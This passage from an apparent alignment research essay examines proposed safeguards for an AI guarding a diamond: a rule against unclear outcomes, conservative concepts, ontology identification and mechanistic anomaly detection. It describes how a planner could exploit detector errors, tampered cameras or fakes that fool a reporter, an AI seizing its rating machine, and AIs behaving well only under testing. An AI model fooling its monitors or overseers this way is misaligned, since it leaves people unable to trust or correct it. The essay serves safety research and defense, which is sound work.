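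The test as stated also counts events that the AI has nothing to do with. Suppose there is a 3% chance that some company will begin uploading people next year unless the vault's AI stops it. Any plan for guarding the diamond that leaves the company alone then has at least a 0.03 chance of ending in a world where "Is everyone alive?" has no clear answer, so it fails a cap of 0.01. Only plans in which the AI stops the company can pass, which nobody proposing the rule wants. The rule should forbid the AI to cause unclear situations without requiring it to prevent other people from causing them. To do this, it has to compare each plan with what would have happened otherwise, as impact limits do.

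### Which questions count

A rule that covers only the owner's question would protect only the diamond's status. The AI could keep the diamond on its pedestal and replace the guard's brain with a machine that never sleeps. So the list has to include questions about people, and probably many such questions.

A long list of questions makes the rule much stricter than it looks. Suppose a plan has a 0.01 chance of making any given question unclear, and that these chances are independent. With one question on the list, the plan just passes a cap of 0.01. With 200, the chance that at least one becomes unclear is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. In practice the figure would be lower because the chances are not independent: a single strange machine tends to make many questions unclear at once. The designers still have to choose between a cap on each question and a cap on the whole list, and the choice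 matters more as the list grows.

Some questions don't belong on the list. "Is it a warm day?" has no clear answer for much of the spring, so no plan could pass a rule that included it. People get by with such questions because little depends on the borderline cases. The list should hold questions that are nearly always clear now and that people would be alarmed to find unclear, such as whether their children are alive. This leaves out much that people care about. Whether a marriage is happy or a town is thriving is often unclear already, so the rule can't protect these things by keeping the questions clear.

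### Resemblance to past cases

The nearest earlier idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wanted AI systems to stick to typical examples of what people ask for. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on a website where he and others wrote about alignment, introduces it with a guessing game. Someone has a numerical concept in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of it, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest guess is "all odd numbers". A conservative guess is a fairly simple category that also admits as few things as possible, such as "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" or, narrower still, "all primes between 3 and 19". The list "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower again, but the page excludes it for not being simple. (A commenter doubted this, since with so few numbers it may take less to list them than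 to define "prime".)

An AI needs this kind of caution because it can reach options that its training examples never included. Suppose it is trained to produce smiles, using pictures of smiling faces as examples. The simplest concept that fits the pictures might also include tiny molecular smiley faces, and the AI could make a great many of those. They would fit the concept but be very unlike the examples, just as 9⁹⁹⁹ is odd like 3 and 19 but otherwise very different from them.

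Yudkowsky's main example is a burrito. The AI sees five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. People could try to rule out poison by including a burrito containing botulinum toxin among the bad examples, but the AI might then use ricin. If they add a ricin example, it might use radioactive iodine. A conservative AI would make something very similar to the five good burritos. Since none of those is poisonous, nobody would need to think of every poison. The new burrito itself has to be similar to the good ones, not just look similar in a picture, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

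Conservative planning applies the same caution to methods. To make a burrito, the AI buys ingredients and cooks them, because burritos are usually made that way, rather than building tiny machines to assemble one from molecules. In a video game where the human players have only ever walked, it would move a box by walking even if it could fly. Arbital's page allows exceptions, such as when the molecular method would have far fewer side effects than any other. The AI could then flag that step as unusual and let the user check it before going ahead. This resembles the determinacy rule's request for approval but has a different trigger.

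A thing can be unlike every past instance and still have a clear status. We can answer "yes" to "Is 9⁹⁹⁹ odd?" without having seen the number before. If the vault's AI fires the diamond into the sun, that is unprecedented, but the diamond is definitely not safe. A thing can also resemble past instances and have an unclear status. A tortilla wrapped loosely around the usual filling and left open at both ends looks a lot like the five burritos, but people may not agree that it is one. So a plan can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

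Conservatism is stricter about novelty. It would flag the whole plan of moving the diamond with unfamiliar machinery, while the determinacy rule counts only the 0.02 chance of an unclear result as a problem. If better machinery reduced that chance to zero, the rule would count nothing against the plan. Conservatism also protects people from dangers they forgot to ask about. A burrito full of ricin is still clearly a burrito, so the determinacy rule does nothing about the poison unless someone has asked the AI to make sure the food is safe. But resemblance to the past doesn't help in choosing among new things, some of which are harmless and many of which people will want. The determinacy rule is meant to distinguish new things that leave the questions clear, such as a new kind of lock, from those that make them unclear, such as a new kind of person.

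A third problem, distinct from both ideas, is what the user meant. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of photographs in which every camouflaged tank is in sunshine and every empty forest is under cloud. The AI can't tell whether the user is interested in tanks or in sunny days. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) includes detecting such cases among its eight research areas. The video game CoinRun poses the same problem, because an agent can confuse getting a coin with going to the right. *CoinRun* (2023) describes experiments in which a "prudent" agent tries to do both, and another agent shows a person images of the two possible goals and learns from one bit of feedback which is correct.

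One bit is enough there because the person already knows the answer. The owner of a rebuilt diamond doesn't know whether it is the same stone, and asking would force the owner to make a new decision. The prudent approach applies better to the diamond. A diamond that never leaves its pedestal is safe on every reasonable reading of "safe", so an AI that tries to satisfy all the readings will leave it there and never have to choose between them.

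### Whether the AI would learn this caution anyway

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the report on the SmartVault, doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal, Christiano (2016) said he felt hopeless about getting an AI to extend the concept "burrito" to new cases in the way people intend. But people might instead have a process they can actually run that identifies burritos given enough time, and only want the AI to avoid mistakes. In that case, he argued, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it without being told to, because making definite burritos earns it a high reward.

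Yudkowsky answered that generalising cautiously from a few burritos seemed much easier than building an ideal judge of burritos, which would have to know about every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether the AI might seize control of the machine that gives the ratings. Christiano replied that it depends on how strong the judge has to be. If people check only about 1% of the burritos, they can give the judge 50 times the cook's resources, and a judge modestly stronger than the cook may be enough. He thought this was probably true but was "certainly not sure". He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

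Christiano's argument carries over to the determinacy rule and simplifies it. If the judge gives low marks to unclear outcomes, the AI will learn to avoid them, and nobody has to build a separate mechanism to keep it within the determinate range. But the judge must be able to answer "unclear." If someone defines a burrito as whatever a certain process would eventually identify as one, that process gives a verdict on every object and never answers "unclear." Its verdict on a rebuilt diamond would depend on how people happened to build the process.

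A commenter on Arbital's list of open problems proposed something even closer to the rule. The AI would consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the object most likely to be one, rather than the most burrito-like object. This resembles a planner that looks for the highest chance of a clear "yes". Someone replied that such an AI might still make something strange. If its good examples were fresh and its bad ones stale, it might make something far fresher than anything in a normal kitchen. Or it might learn to model the labellers and make a weird object whose appearance leaves them certain that it is a burrito. People can be certain about a case that has no answer, so a reporter that learns from their confidence does not learn whether the question has an answer.

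### What a strong search does to the rule

Arbital's page, which proposes conservatism, also warns that conservatism must have no loopholes if people rely on it to prevent disasters, since a powerful AI puts heavy pressure on any that exist. Even a simple and narrow concept may include a few dangerous instances that a determined search would find even if ordinary use never did.

The same is true of "clear". Suppose the reporter mistakes an unclear plan for a clear one only once in 10,000 times. If a planner examines a million unclear plans, the reporter will wrongly label about 100 of them clear. Some of these may be the highest-scoring plans available, since a planner that can dismantle and rebuild things has more ways to defeat a thief than one that can't. The planner could then easily carry out one of the mislabeled plans. Even such a low error rate gives poor protection, because the planner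 picks the highest-scoring plan it finds rather than a random one.

The page suggests two remedies. The AI could send unusual steps to the user, which works only as well as the user's checking. Alternatively, a stricter definition could count a plan as unusual if it is the only conservative option with some further property the AI was searching for. This would catch a burrito that is normal except that it is the one in a billion that also serves another of the AI's goals. But every plan the AI chooses is special in at least one way, because the AI chose it, and no one has shown how to make an exception for this without reopening the loophole.

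### Clear outcomes that are bad

If a thief has taken the diamond, the answer to "Is it safe?" is clearly "no", and everyone would agree if they could see what had happened. A plan that leaves the door open all night has chances of 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0 for "unclear", so it passes any cap on the chance of "unclear". The rule removes some plans but doesn't test whether the rest are good. The AI rejects the open-door plan because its goal is a "yes", and it can do that only if the reporter is honest. The rule also allows a fake diamond behind a tampered camera, the kind of case that mainly concerned Christiano and colleagues.

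The gap is widest for questions that are on the list but not part of the AI's goal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people ask an AI to paint every car on Earth pink, and it goes on to dismantle stars to make more cars and paint. Conservative planning would flag the first star. The determinacy rule might not, because the new cars would clearly be cars and clearly be pink, and the people who lived near the star would clearly be dead. If the rule covers "Are they alive?" but the AI's goal mentions only paint, a clear "no" satisfies the rule as well as a clear "yes" does.

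The designers therefore have to make the AI seek good answers to the questions on the list as well as clear ones.

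## Whether an AI can tell where clear answers end

To apply the determinacy rule, an AI first has to judge how likely a plan is to leave some human question without an answer. The diamond example used an invented 0.02 chance that unfamiliar machinery would make it unclear whether the diamond is safe. A real AI would have to work out such numbers from its own forecasts, and it may need a direct translator to do so.

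### A judgment that needs the missing translator

The difficulty is circular:

1. The predictor represents the result of a plan in its own categories, which may be positions of atoms or something stranger.
2. Whether a question is clear in that result depends on what people mean by words such as "diamond" and "safe".
3. So judging whether the question is clear takes a reliable way to connect the predictor's categories with human concepts.
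4. A direct translator would supply that connection, but no known training method is sure to produce one.

The rule is therefore no way around the translation problem, since an AI can't apply the rule until someone has solved it.

Directly training a detector for unclear cases runs into the same trouble. Suppose people label thousands of scenes from the vault as "clear" or "unclear". A detector could fit the labels by tracking whether the question has a clear answer, or by tracking whether a person watching the video would think it has one. The second detector is the human simulator again, trained on a different question. If the AI dismantles the diamond every evening and rebuilds it by morning, only the first detector would output "unclear".

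Perhaps an AI could call a case "unclear" whenever it finds something it can't translate into human language. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI's outputs could have meanings that no human language can express. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger. An AI searches hospital records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and finds one crucial factor, which is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may not fit any human category, such as disease or poison.

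That test would label some clear cases unclear and some unclear cases clear. The people whom the nameless factor has killed are clearly dead, even if nobody can say what killed them. The rebuilt diamond is easy to describe in familiar words, since a machine took the stone apart and put the same atoms back in the same places, but that description doesn't settle whether this is the same stone. Calling the rebuilt diamond "clear" is the worse error because it would defeat the purpose of the rule, while calling the deaths "unclear" would only make the AI reject some good plans.

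When translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest "bridging", which means finding a human concept that plays a similar role. They compare this to a listener who hears "ouch" and takes it as the report "I am in pain". Expressing pain is different from reporting it, but the listener understands enough to help. Bridging may be a good way to talk with a strange AI, but it is a bad way to look for unclear cases. The human concept nearest to the rebuilt stone is probably "the same diamond", so an AI that used bridging would hide the mismatch between the concept and the stone, which the owner needs to know about.

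### How a reporter could enlarge its own training set

The forum post on automated ontology identification, which introduced the idea of a conservative reporter, tries to prove that this kind of worry is justified. It suggests that no automatic method can safely extend a human concept from cases people understand to cases they don't.

They start with a set C of cases in which a question has a correct "yes" or "no" answer. C contains an easy set E. People can answer the question correctly for every case in E, and they can tell whether a given case belongs to E. For the vault, E might contain the plans that use only one actuator. A decision boundary B is the set of cases for which a reporter answers "yes". B is conservative if every "yes" is correct, and helpful relative to E if it includes at least one case outside E.

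An automated ontology identifier ("identifier" for short) is a method that, given labelled cases from E and a suitable predictor, always finds a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. A predictor is suitable if some simple function of its internal values would be such a reporter. For example, the diamond might be safe whenever two particular neurons in the network are active on average. The paper doesn't define "simple" because its argument doesn't depend on the definition.

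Now suppose an identifier exists. Let B₀ be the easy cases whose answer is "yes". The identifier finds a reporter with boundary B₁, which includes, say, one plan that uses two actuators. Nobody can check that plan. But B₁ is conservative, so the "yes" must be right, and people can add the plan to their training data as though they had labelled it themselves:

B′ = B₀ ∪ B₁

E′ = E₀ ∪ B₁

Neither B₀ nor B₁ contains a wrong "yes", so B′ doesn't either. People then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and run the identifier again with E′ as the easy set. The identifier has to find at least one case outside E′. People add what it finds in the same way, then repeat the process. They keep all the reporters and accept a "yes" from any of them.

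The authors claim that if this process reaches a fixed point, where another round would change nothing, the reporters together answer every case in C correctly. The proof is short. A round changes nothing only if there is no suitable predictor for the current easy set, and the authors assume there always is one until E has grown to all of C. (This asks slightly too much. If every case left outside E has the answer "no", a conservative reporter has no "yes" to find there. The assumption should apply only while a "yes" case remains, and then the claim holds.)

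If all this is right, labels for plans with one actuator would be enough to build an oracle for plans of any complexity. The authors find that incredible and offer it as a reason to doubt that identifiers exist. But they found no formal contradiction, and they haven't shown that the process ever reaches a fixed point.

Readers of the post pointed out that the construction needs perfect reporters, because every mistake becomes training data. One reader imagined 20 on/off actuators, which have about a million combinations, half of them safe. If the reporters wrongly add one case in 1,024, the chance of collecting all the safe combinations without a mistake is about 10⁻²²³. The authors agreed that perfect accuracy was unreasonable. They suggested training several reporters on separate sensors, such as cameras and microphones, and accepting only the cases where all of them answer "yes". If two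 reporters are each wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time. Another reader replied that the mistakes might not be independent. If a hundred reporters all fail on the same 1% of cases, using all of them is no more accurate than using one.

The most damaging example uses another reporter from the paper, which has to tell whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. A reader proposed simple essays under 100,000 characters long as the easy set. In each round, the reporter learns to delete one more space from the end of an essay before classifying it, so it can handle essays one character over the limit, then two, and so on forever. Every round is conservative and helpful, but the reporter never learns more about astrology. A vault reporter could make the same kind of progress by learning to ignore one more flick of a light switch each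 round.

So the requirement to get at least one new case right is too weak to show that an identifier must generalise either not at all or a great deal. The authors accepted this and thought they might need to require each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases. That is a much stronger assumption, so it would be less surprising if no method satisfied it.

### What a set of examples can settle

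Several readers objected that repeating the process can't create information. If a reporter has already drawn every justified conclusion from its training data, adding its own answers to that data can't teach it anything. The authors replied that the rounds might be steps in a single long calculation. The information in the original examples would limit how far that calculation could go, and the objection doesn't settle how much they contained.

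Both points are right, as a sudoku puzzle shows. Filling in one square lets the solver fill in others, but it adds no information, because the printed clues already determine the whole grid. If there are too few clues, more than one completed grid fits them. A careful solver then fills in only the squares on which all these grids agree.

One reader proposed replacing the whole argument about repetition with roughly the following. People in two settings give identical labels to every easy case, but the correct answer to some harder case is "yes" in one setting and "no" in the other. A conservative reporter can't tell which setting it is in, so it must not answer "yes". The reply was that this argument seemed to rule out learning that does happen. Any collection of labelled cats and dogs is also compatible with some question that isn't quite about cats and dogs, yet classifiers learn to tell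 the two animals apart. People can also learn a concept from very few examples and see that someone else has learned it.

LessWrong's *Ontology*, a reference page on the same forum, offers an explanation of how people manage this. Two English speakers, Alice and Bob, have nearly the same set of objects in mind when they say "chair". They also have few categories compared with the astronomical number of overlapping sets they could have used, so after seeing a few chairs, both settle on about the same category. Their habits of generalising rule out most of the possible categories, much as the rules of sudoku rule out most ways of completing the grid.

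A learner of this kind stops when the remaining possibilities conflict, so it needs no separate knowledge of where to stop. But it stops in the right place only if its rules for generalising are right. If it has too few rules, it leaves nearly everything blank, and if its rules are too strong, it fills in squares that should have stayed empty.

Another objection, raised by one reader, is that the meaning of the set C shifts. The definition of C excludes cases where the question has no answer, but the paper's explanation of why the oracle would be incredible is that it extends human concepts to situations where people would have to revise them. If C contains only clear cases, the oracle is less astonishing, because it only finds answers that already exist. If C also contains cases where the concept needs revising, the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists becomes much stronger,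 and it is no surprise that it leads to a strange conclusion.

This objection defeats the formal argument, but it doesn't save the determinacy rule. An AI that follows the rule has to know where C ends, and defining C as the set of clear cases doesn't help anyone find that boundary.

### The mirror-imaged dog

The authors' broader conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the proof. They think an identifier must either know when to stop extending a concept or go on extending it forever, and that both would take knowledge of human values. People revise a concept when it stops serving their purposes, as the organisers of a paragliding event had to when an experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. An AI that can tell when people would want to revise a concept must therefore know their purposes. But the labels in its training data show only where diamonds are, and the authors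 ask how it could have learned about human purposes from those.

A reader suggested that the easy cases might contain nearly everything an AI needs to know about when to stop. An author replied with the example of a robot that operates on a pet dog and turns its whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All the organs work. But living things are built from molecules that come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all food on Earth has the wrong handedness for the mirrored dog, so it can't digest any of it and starves. To an owner who has never heard of molecular handedness, the organs will look normal even in an autopsy.

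Suppose the robot mirrors the diamond instead. The author thinks the diamond is obviously still in the vault, because nobody minds which way round it is. Moving or rotating either the dog or the diamond is harmless too. Geometry alone doesn't explain why mirroring is dangerous for the dog but not for the diamond. The author concludes that an AI would have to know what people value in a dog.

The dog example mixes a question that has a clear answer with one that may not. The answer to "Will it be able to eat?" is clearly "no", and an owner who thought to ask would reject the operation. "Is it healthy?" is harder. Someone could say that the dog is healthy and merely has nothing to eat, like a healthy dog in an empty house. Others would say that a dog that can't live on any food in the world is not healthy. Either way, the AI shouldn't answer with a plain "yes", but a reporter that has learned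 only that healthy dogs have working organs would.

Avoiding this mistake probably doesn't take much knowledge of values, though. In response to the example, the reader suggested that any set of training cases has a larger set around it in which nothing has gone too far. This larger set would at least include whatever follows logically from the training cases. The mirrored dog could fall outside it, and then no one would have to decide whether the dog is healthy.

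There is also a physical difference between mirroring and the harmless changes. Dogs and diamonds move and turn all the time, but no amount of moving and turning will make a solid object into its own mirror image, just as no one can turn a left shoe into a right one. An AI that had learned which kinds of change ordinarily happen could treat mirroring as unfamiliar without knowing anything about what people want from dogs. It would call the mirrored diamond "unclear" as well, and this would be a false alarm if the owner doesn't mind. (It might not be entirely false. The robot would presumably have to take the diamond apart to mirror it, which makes it unclear whether it is still the same stone.)

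So the AI needs knowledge of values to permit the mirrored diamond, but perhaps not to refuse the mirrored dog. The author agreed that refusing both would be reasonable, but found it hard to see how a reporter would learn to do this by itself. Someone could manually add a ban on mirroring, but a similar example would soon appear. Banning all sophisticated plans would put the AI at a disadvantage against less cautious AIs.

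### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

One reader proposed solving the whole puzzle with out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the data a system was trained on. An important advantage is that a detector could measure unfamiliarity in the predictor's own categories without translating anything into human concepts, which would avoid the third step of the circle.

The same author agreed that this is the right sort of goal, but thought it subtle. Every situation is new in some way. The training data won't include the diamond in every position and at every angle, and the AI should still answer confidently when the diamond is two inches to the left. The author concluded that the detector has to flag cases that are unfamiliar in ways that matter to people, so it again depends on human values. Tracking which changes are common would help somewhat, as it does with the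 dog, but every new lock and every new medicine also causes changes that have never happened before.

Image generators show another problem. The reader who proposed this method observed that a program trained on photographs of faces can produce new faces without producing things that aren't faces, so it seems to have learned where faces end. Someone else replied that drawing good examples is different from judging examples that come from elsewhere. The program could estimate how probable a picture is and reject the improbable ones. But much of a real photograph's improbability comes from its fine, random detail, so a smooth picture with little detail can count as highly probable even if it looks nothing like a face. Similarly, a planner's search could find strange plans that pass as ordinary.

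Another suggestion was that a reporter should become less confident as it moves away from the labelled cases, so that it never gives its own guesses as much weight as the original labels. Another reader approved, and thought that people can only estimate from the training data how probable it is that the diamond is in the room. Lowering confidence in this way does remove the strange oracle, since the reporter's confidence drops too low before it gets very far from the labelled cases. But the determinacy rule would need to treat low confidence as "unclear", and a reporter can also have low confidence because nobody knows whether a thief will get in tonight. An AI that avoided every situation with that kind of uncertainty could hardly guard anything.

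### A detector that makes only one kind of mistake

The rule doesn't require a perfect detector. One that sometimes calls a clear case "unclear" wastes good plans but lets nothing dangerous through.

A detector that calls everything "unclear" never mistakes an unclear case for a clear one, but it is useless. A useful detector must also correctly call some cases "clear" that people haven't labelled. The post places the same two requirements on a reporter, and they are no weaker when the question is "Is it clear whether the diamond is safe?"

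Training data for recognizing questions without clear answers is much easier to collect than training data for detecting hidden thefts. People can't correctly label a scene when a thief has hidden the theft from them, but they may have all the facts about a question that has no answer. Anyone can describe three women who each have a claim to be a child's mother, or a diamond that a machine has taken apart and rebuilt, and confidently label the case "unclear". People could write many thousands of such descriptions, along with clear cases that sound just as odd.

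This means the detector has to get a full and honest description of a situation from the predictor, then determine whether people's words still apply to that situation.

Knowing whether words still apply seems manageable for a language model, which learns from far more than a set of labels. The authors ask where information about human values could come from if the labels concern only diamonds, and one source is human writing. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that current models begin by training on a vast amount of it, and so need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. A model that has read what people write about their pets could well learn that people want their dogs to be able to eat.

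Getting the description out of the predictor is the original problem of eliciting what an AI knows. This is harder than it sounds, because a true description can leave out the one thing that matters. "All the organs are intact and working normally" is true of the mirrored dog, but it doesn't mention the mirroring. An AI doesn't have to settle what a word means in a strange case before it can call the case unclear, so the circle isn't vicious in that sense. But the rule still depends on an honest reporter, so it can't replace one.

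People could test such a detector on kinds of transformation left out of its training. For example, they might train it on diamonds that have been split, ground up or swapped, then test it on diamonds that have been dismantled and rebuilt, and count how often it calls an unclear case "clear". The test should also include questions that have answers nobody knows, to check that the detector isn't just responding to difficulty.

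If a detector makes no mistakes on n independent test cases, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that it is wrong less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 unclear cases with no mistakes, and even that error rate gives poor protection against a planner that searches very widely. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the detector will be used on, but the rule exists mainly for transformations people haven't thought of, and they can't write tests about those.

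### Whether good enough is enough

Joe Carlsmith's essay gives the best reason to think that an imperfect detector might be good enough. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives and that such AIs will lead to disaster. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but he argues that an AI's motives have to be exactly right only if people intend to let it pursue its own long-term goals as hard as it can. An AI that follows instructions and rejects dangerous options has more room for error.

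He compares such an AI to programs that recognise cats. They evidently don't see cats as people do, since slight alterations to a picture can fool them but not a person. They still classify new photographs well enough to be useful. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI could still be honest whenever it matters. Similarly, Bob and Sally might disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to lie in it.

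An AI's notion of "clear" might likewise differ slightly from the human one. It might treat a split diamond as a clear case when people would argue about it, or decline to give an answer about a chipped one. These mistakes would do little harm as long as the AI recognised the most important unclear cases, such as replacing people's brains, among the plans it actually considers.

Carlsmith adds that a concept has to be more accurate if an AI tries to maximise it than if the AI only uses it to sort things. For example, picking out the cats in new photographs is easier than making the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest acts and then decides on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest act. This favors the capped version of the determinacy rule, which only rules plans out. An AI that instead looks for the plan with the highest possible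 chance of a clear "yes" is trying to maximise clarity, so any flaw in its concept of clarity will matter more.

Still, the comparison with programs that recognise cats is weaker for this rule than for many others. We know these programs generalise well because people can look at a new photograph and see whether the program was right. They can't do this with a plan that is too complicated for them to follow. Also, most photographs weren't chosen with the program in mind, whereas the altered pictures that fool it were found by someone searching for them. A planner that searches many plans for the best one that passes the detector is doing much the same thing.

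Carlsmith acknowledges much of this. His comparison sets aside inaccurate training labels and AIs that deliberately behave well during testing, and he says an AI that might destroy the world needs to be radically more reliable than an image classifier. He also says a constrained AI may find a harmful route that its constraints don't cover. This could happen if its picture of the world changes. If it learned what "lying" means while thinking in something like Newton's physics, the concept may no longer apply in the same way once it thinks in something like quantum mechanics. A learned notion of "clear" could fail for the same reason, perhaps without any sign.

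He is mostly optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, whose dangerous options people can still restrict and whose work they can still check. He hopes people can keep training these AIs on the tasks they perform, so that the AIs never have to generalise very far. A detector for unclear cases is most likely to work under the same conditions, because people could describe many of the plans in full and correct the detector's mistakes. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives that happen to produce good behavior in AIs much smarter than people, and he wants researchers to use the earlier AIs to find a better method before such AIs exist.

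## Checking for abnormal causes instead of unclear concepts

A detector for unclear cases needs a way to identify where words such as "diamond" stop applying. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a safeguard that is meant to work without one. It starts from cases where the diamond looked safe because it was safe, and identifies what inside the predictor led to those forecasts. If the predictor reaches the same forecast for a new plan in some other way, the safeguard raises an alarm. The nightly rebuilding of the diamond should set off this alarm without anyone having to decide whether the result is the same stone.

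"Mechanistic" means that the anomaly lies in how the AI reaches its output. Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the method looks for unusual reasoning because people may be unable to measure what is wrong with the behavior itself. If a diamond is two inches to the left of its usual place, the input is new, but the predictor handles it in the usual way, so the method should not flag it.

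### The usual reason for a familiar picture

Christiano outlined the method in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), where "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge. It grew out of the earlier idea of asking an AI why people look normal, but it doesn't rely on the AI's answer. A program would examine the predictor's computation directly:

1. People collect a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
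2. The program finds an explanation, called π, of why the predictor so often forecasts a diamond that stays put in these situations.
3. The planner proposes a new plan, and the forecast video again shows the diamond in place.
4. The program checks whether π still accounts for the forecast. If it doesn't, the planner drops the plan.

In the second step's forecasts, millions of pixels form a diamond that is consistent across camera angles and keeps its shape and position over time. To explain this very specific pattern, π has to refer to the predictor's inputs and its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. It isn't enough to say that training rewarded accuracy, because that is equally true when the predictor correctly forecasts the picture from a hacked camera. If the predictor models physics in detail, π might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes, so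 each frame looks like the one before. People don't need to be able to read π, as long as the program can use it.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, and the frames match only because the thief copied the stone's appearance. If the thief tampers with the camera instead, the light from the pedestal no longer produces the picture. Even an atom-for-atom replica should fail the check. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here the arrangement survived an enormous disturbance because someone engineered that result. The nightly rebuilding should fail the check too. Christiano suspects that no thief can steal the diamond while the camera keeps showing one for the usual reason.

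A real network probably has many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond, and a few cases of tampering may have slipped into the trusted set. Christiano's outline allows for both. Suppose there are N separate reasons, which account for the forecast with probabilities p₁ to p_N. People choose a small number ε that they are confident is larger than the share of bad reasons. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if it covers nearly everything:

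sum of pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

For each new plan, the program searches for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the forecast. The plan counts as abnormal if at least one plausibly good set doesn't explain the forecast.

Here is an invented example with ε at 0.01. In the trusted set, thick glass accounts for 70% of the safe-looking diamonds, a locked door for 29.1%, a guard dog for 0.4%, and unnoticed tampering for 0.5%. A plausibly good set can't leave out the glass or the door, so plans that rely on those pass. It can leave out the tampering, so a plan that relies on tampering fails, even though nobody told the program which of the four reasons was bad. A plan that relies on the dog also fails, which is a false alarm. Christiano considers such false alarms a mild problem. People can lower ε by cleaning up the trusted set, or they can have the AI choose plans that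 work for each reason about as often as the trusted cases did.

### One explanation for safe and stolen diamonds

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Ramana Kumar objected that π might account for the predictor's forecast whether the diamond is safe or stolen. π is about the predictor's circuits, which may not correspond to anything people believe about the world. Suppose π relies on a group of circuits that keeps objects in place over time. These circuits may represent something that coincides with the persistence of objects throughout the trusted set but is slightly different. After a strange enough heist, they could forecast a diamond on the pedestal even though the diamond is gone. π would still account for the forecast, so there would be no alarm.

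This objection is serious because it brings back the ontology mismatch in a method that was supposed to work without translation. Christiano replied that the program checks every plausibly good part of π, so an explanation that covers both the trusted cases and the theft does no harm, provided another covers the trusted cases but not the theft. He also asked what would be happening in the vault to make the stone look undisturbed. If a thief has left a fake, the predictor presumably gets the picture right by representing the fake, which nothing in the trusted cases required. If the predictor is simply mistaken and the real video will show an empty pedestal, people can correct it with more training. Even assuming that the AI's model of the world is as strange as possible, Christiano couldn't find a concrete case in which the method fails.

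Kumar then objected that such a case was impossible by definition. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies, but if the predictor knows this, the usual explanation seems not to apply. Christiano answered that people can look for a predictor that intuitively distinguishes two mechanisms even though no explanation separates them, and that they can also run experiments once someone has built the method.

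ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* works through a small example of the problem from number theory. One test for whether a number n is prime takes a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Passing the test can therefore have two quite different causes, as can a diamond appearing on camera. In this case, a simple change to the test tells them apart. Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test to separate them, but he had no argument that such a test must always exist.

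Neither side can settle this yet, because nobody has defined the kind of explanation the method needs. Christiano acknowledged this, and thought that if the approach failed, the most likely reason would be that nobody could define or find such explanations.

### Abnormal causes and unclear answers

If the method worked perfectly, it would still guard a different boundary from the determinacy rule.

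| | The question has a clear answer | The question has no settled answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary causes** | A guard moves the diamond to another shelf. Is it in the vault? | Carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time over many years. Is it the same ship? |
| **Abnormal causes** | A thief makes the camera show an old picture. Is the diamond in the vault? | A machine takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it. Is it the same stone? |

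The determinacy rule and mechanistic anomaly detection are both meant to stop the rebuilt stone. Anomaly detection is also meant to stop the tampered camera, so it catches hidden theft, which the determinacy rule lets through. But it doesn't stop the ship, which the determinacy rule is meant to do. Carpenters have always replaced planks, so a trusted set of well-kept ships would include many such repairs, and another one would not look abnormal.

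Missing the ship may not matter much, since people have lived with such cases for a long time. A bigger difficulty is that the trusted set determines whether a cause counts as ordinary, but the clarity of an answer depends on what people mean. For the woman with artificial neurons, the alarm should sound on the first night of her treatment. If thousands of patients then have the same treatment and people add them to the trusted set, the alarm will stop, even though it will be no clearer whether she is still the same person.

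The commenter Vaniver noted that people often want things to happen for unusual reasons. For example, a cure for an incurable cancer has to work in an unusual way, because no usual cure exists. Christiano answered that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but her health can have an unusual cause. The light reaching the camera should come from a living patient, however the drug keeps her alive.

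So somebody has to decide which links in the chain of causes must stay ordinary. This is easy for the drug but much harder for the artificial neurons, because the new parts lie between the woman's past and everything she now says and does. The treatment is abnormal if those links have to stay ordinary, but fine if only the light reaching the camera does. The choice depends on what people think it means for her to be alive and to be herself, which is the kind of question the method was supposed to avoid.

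### Experiments on quirky language models

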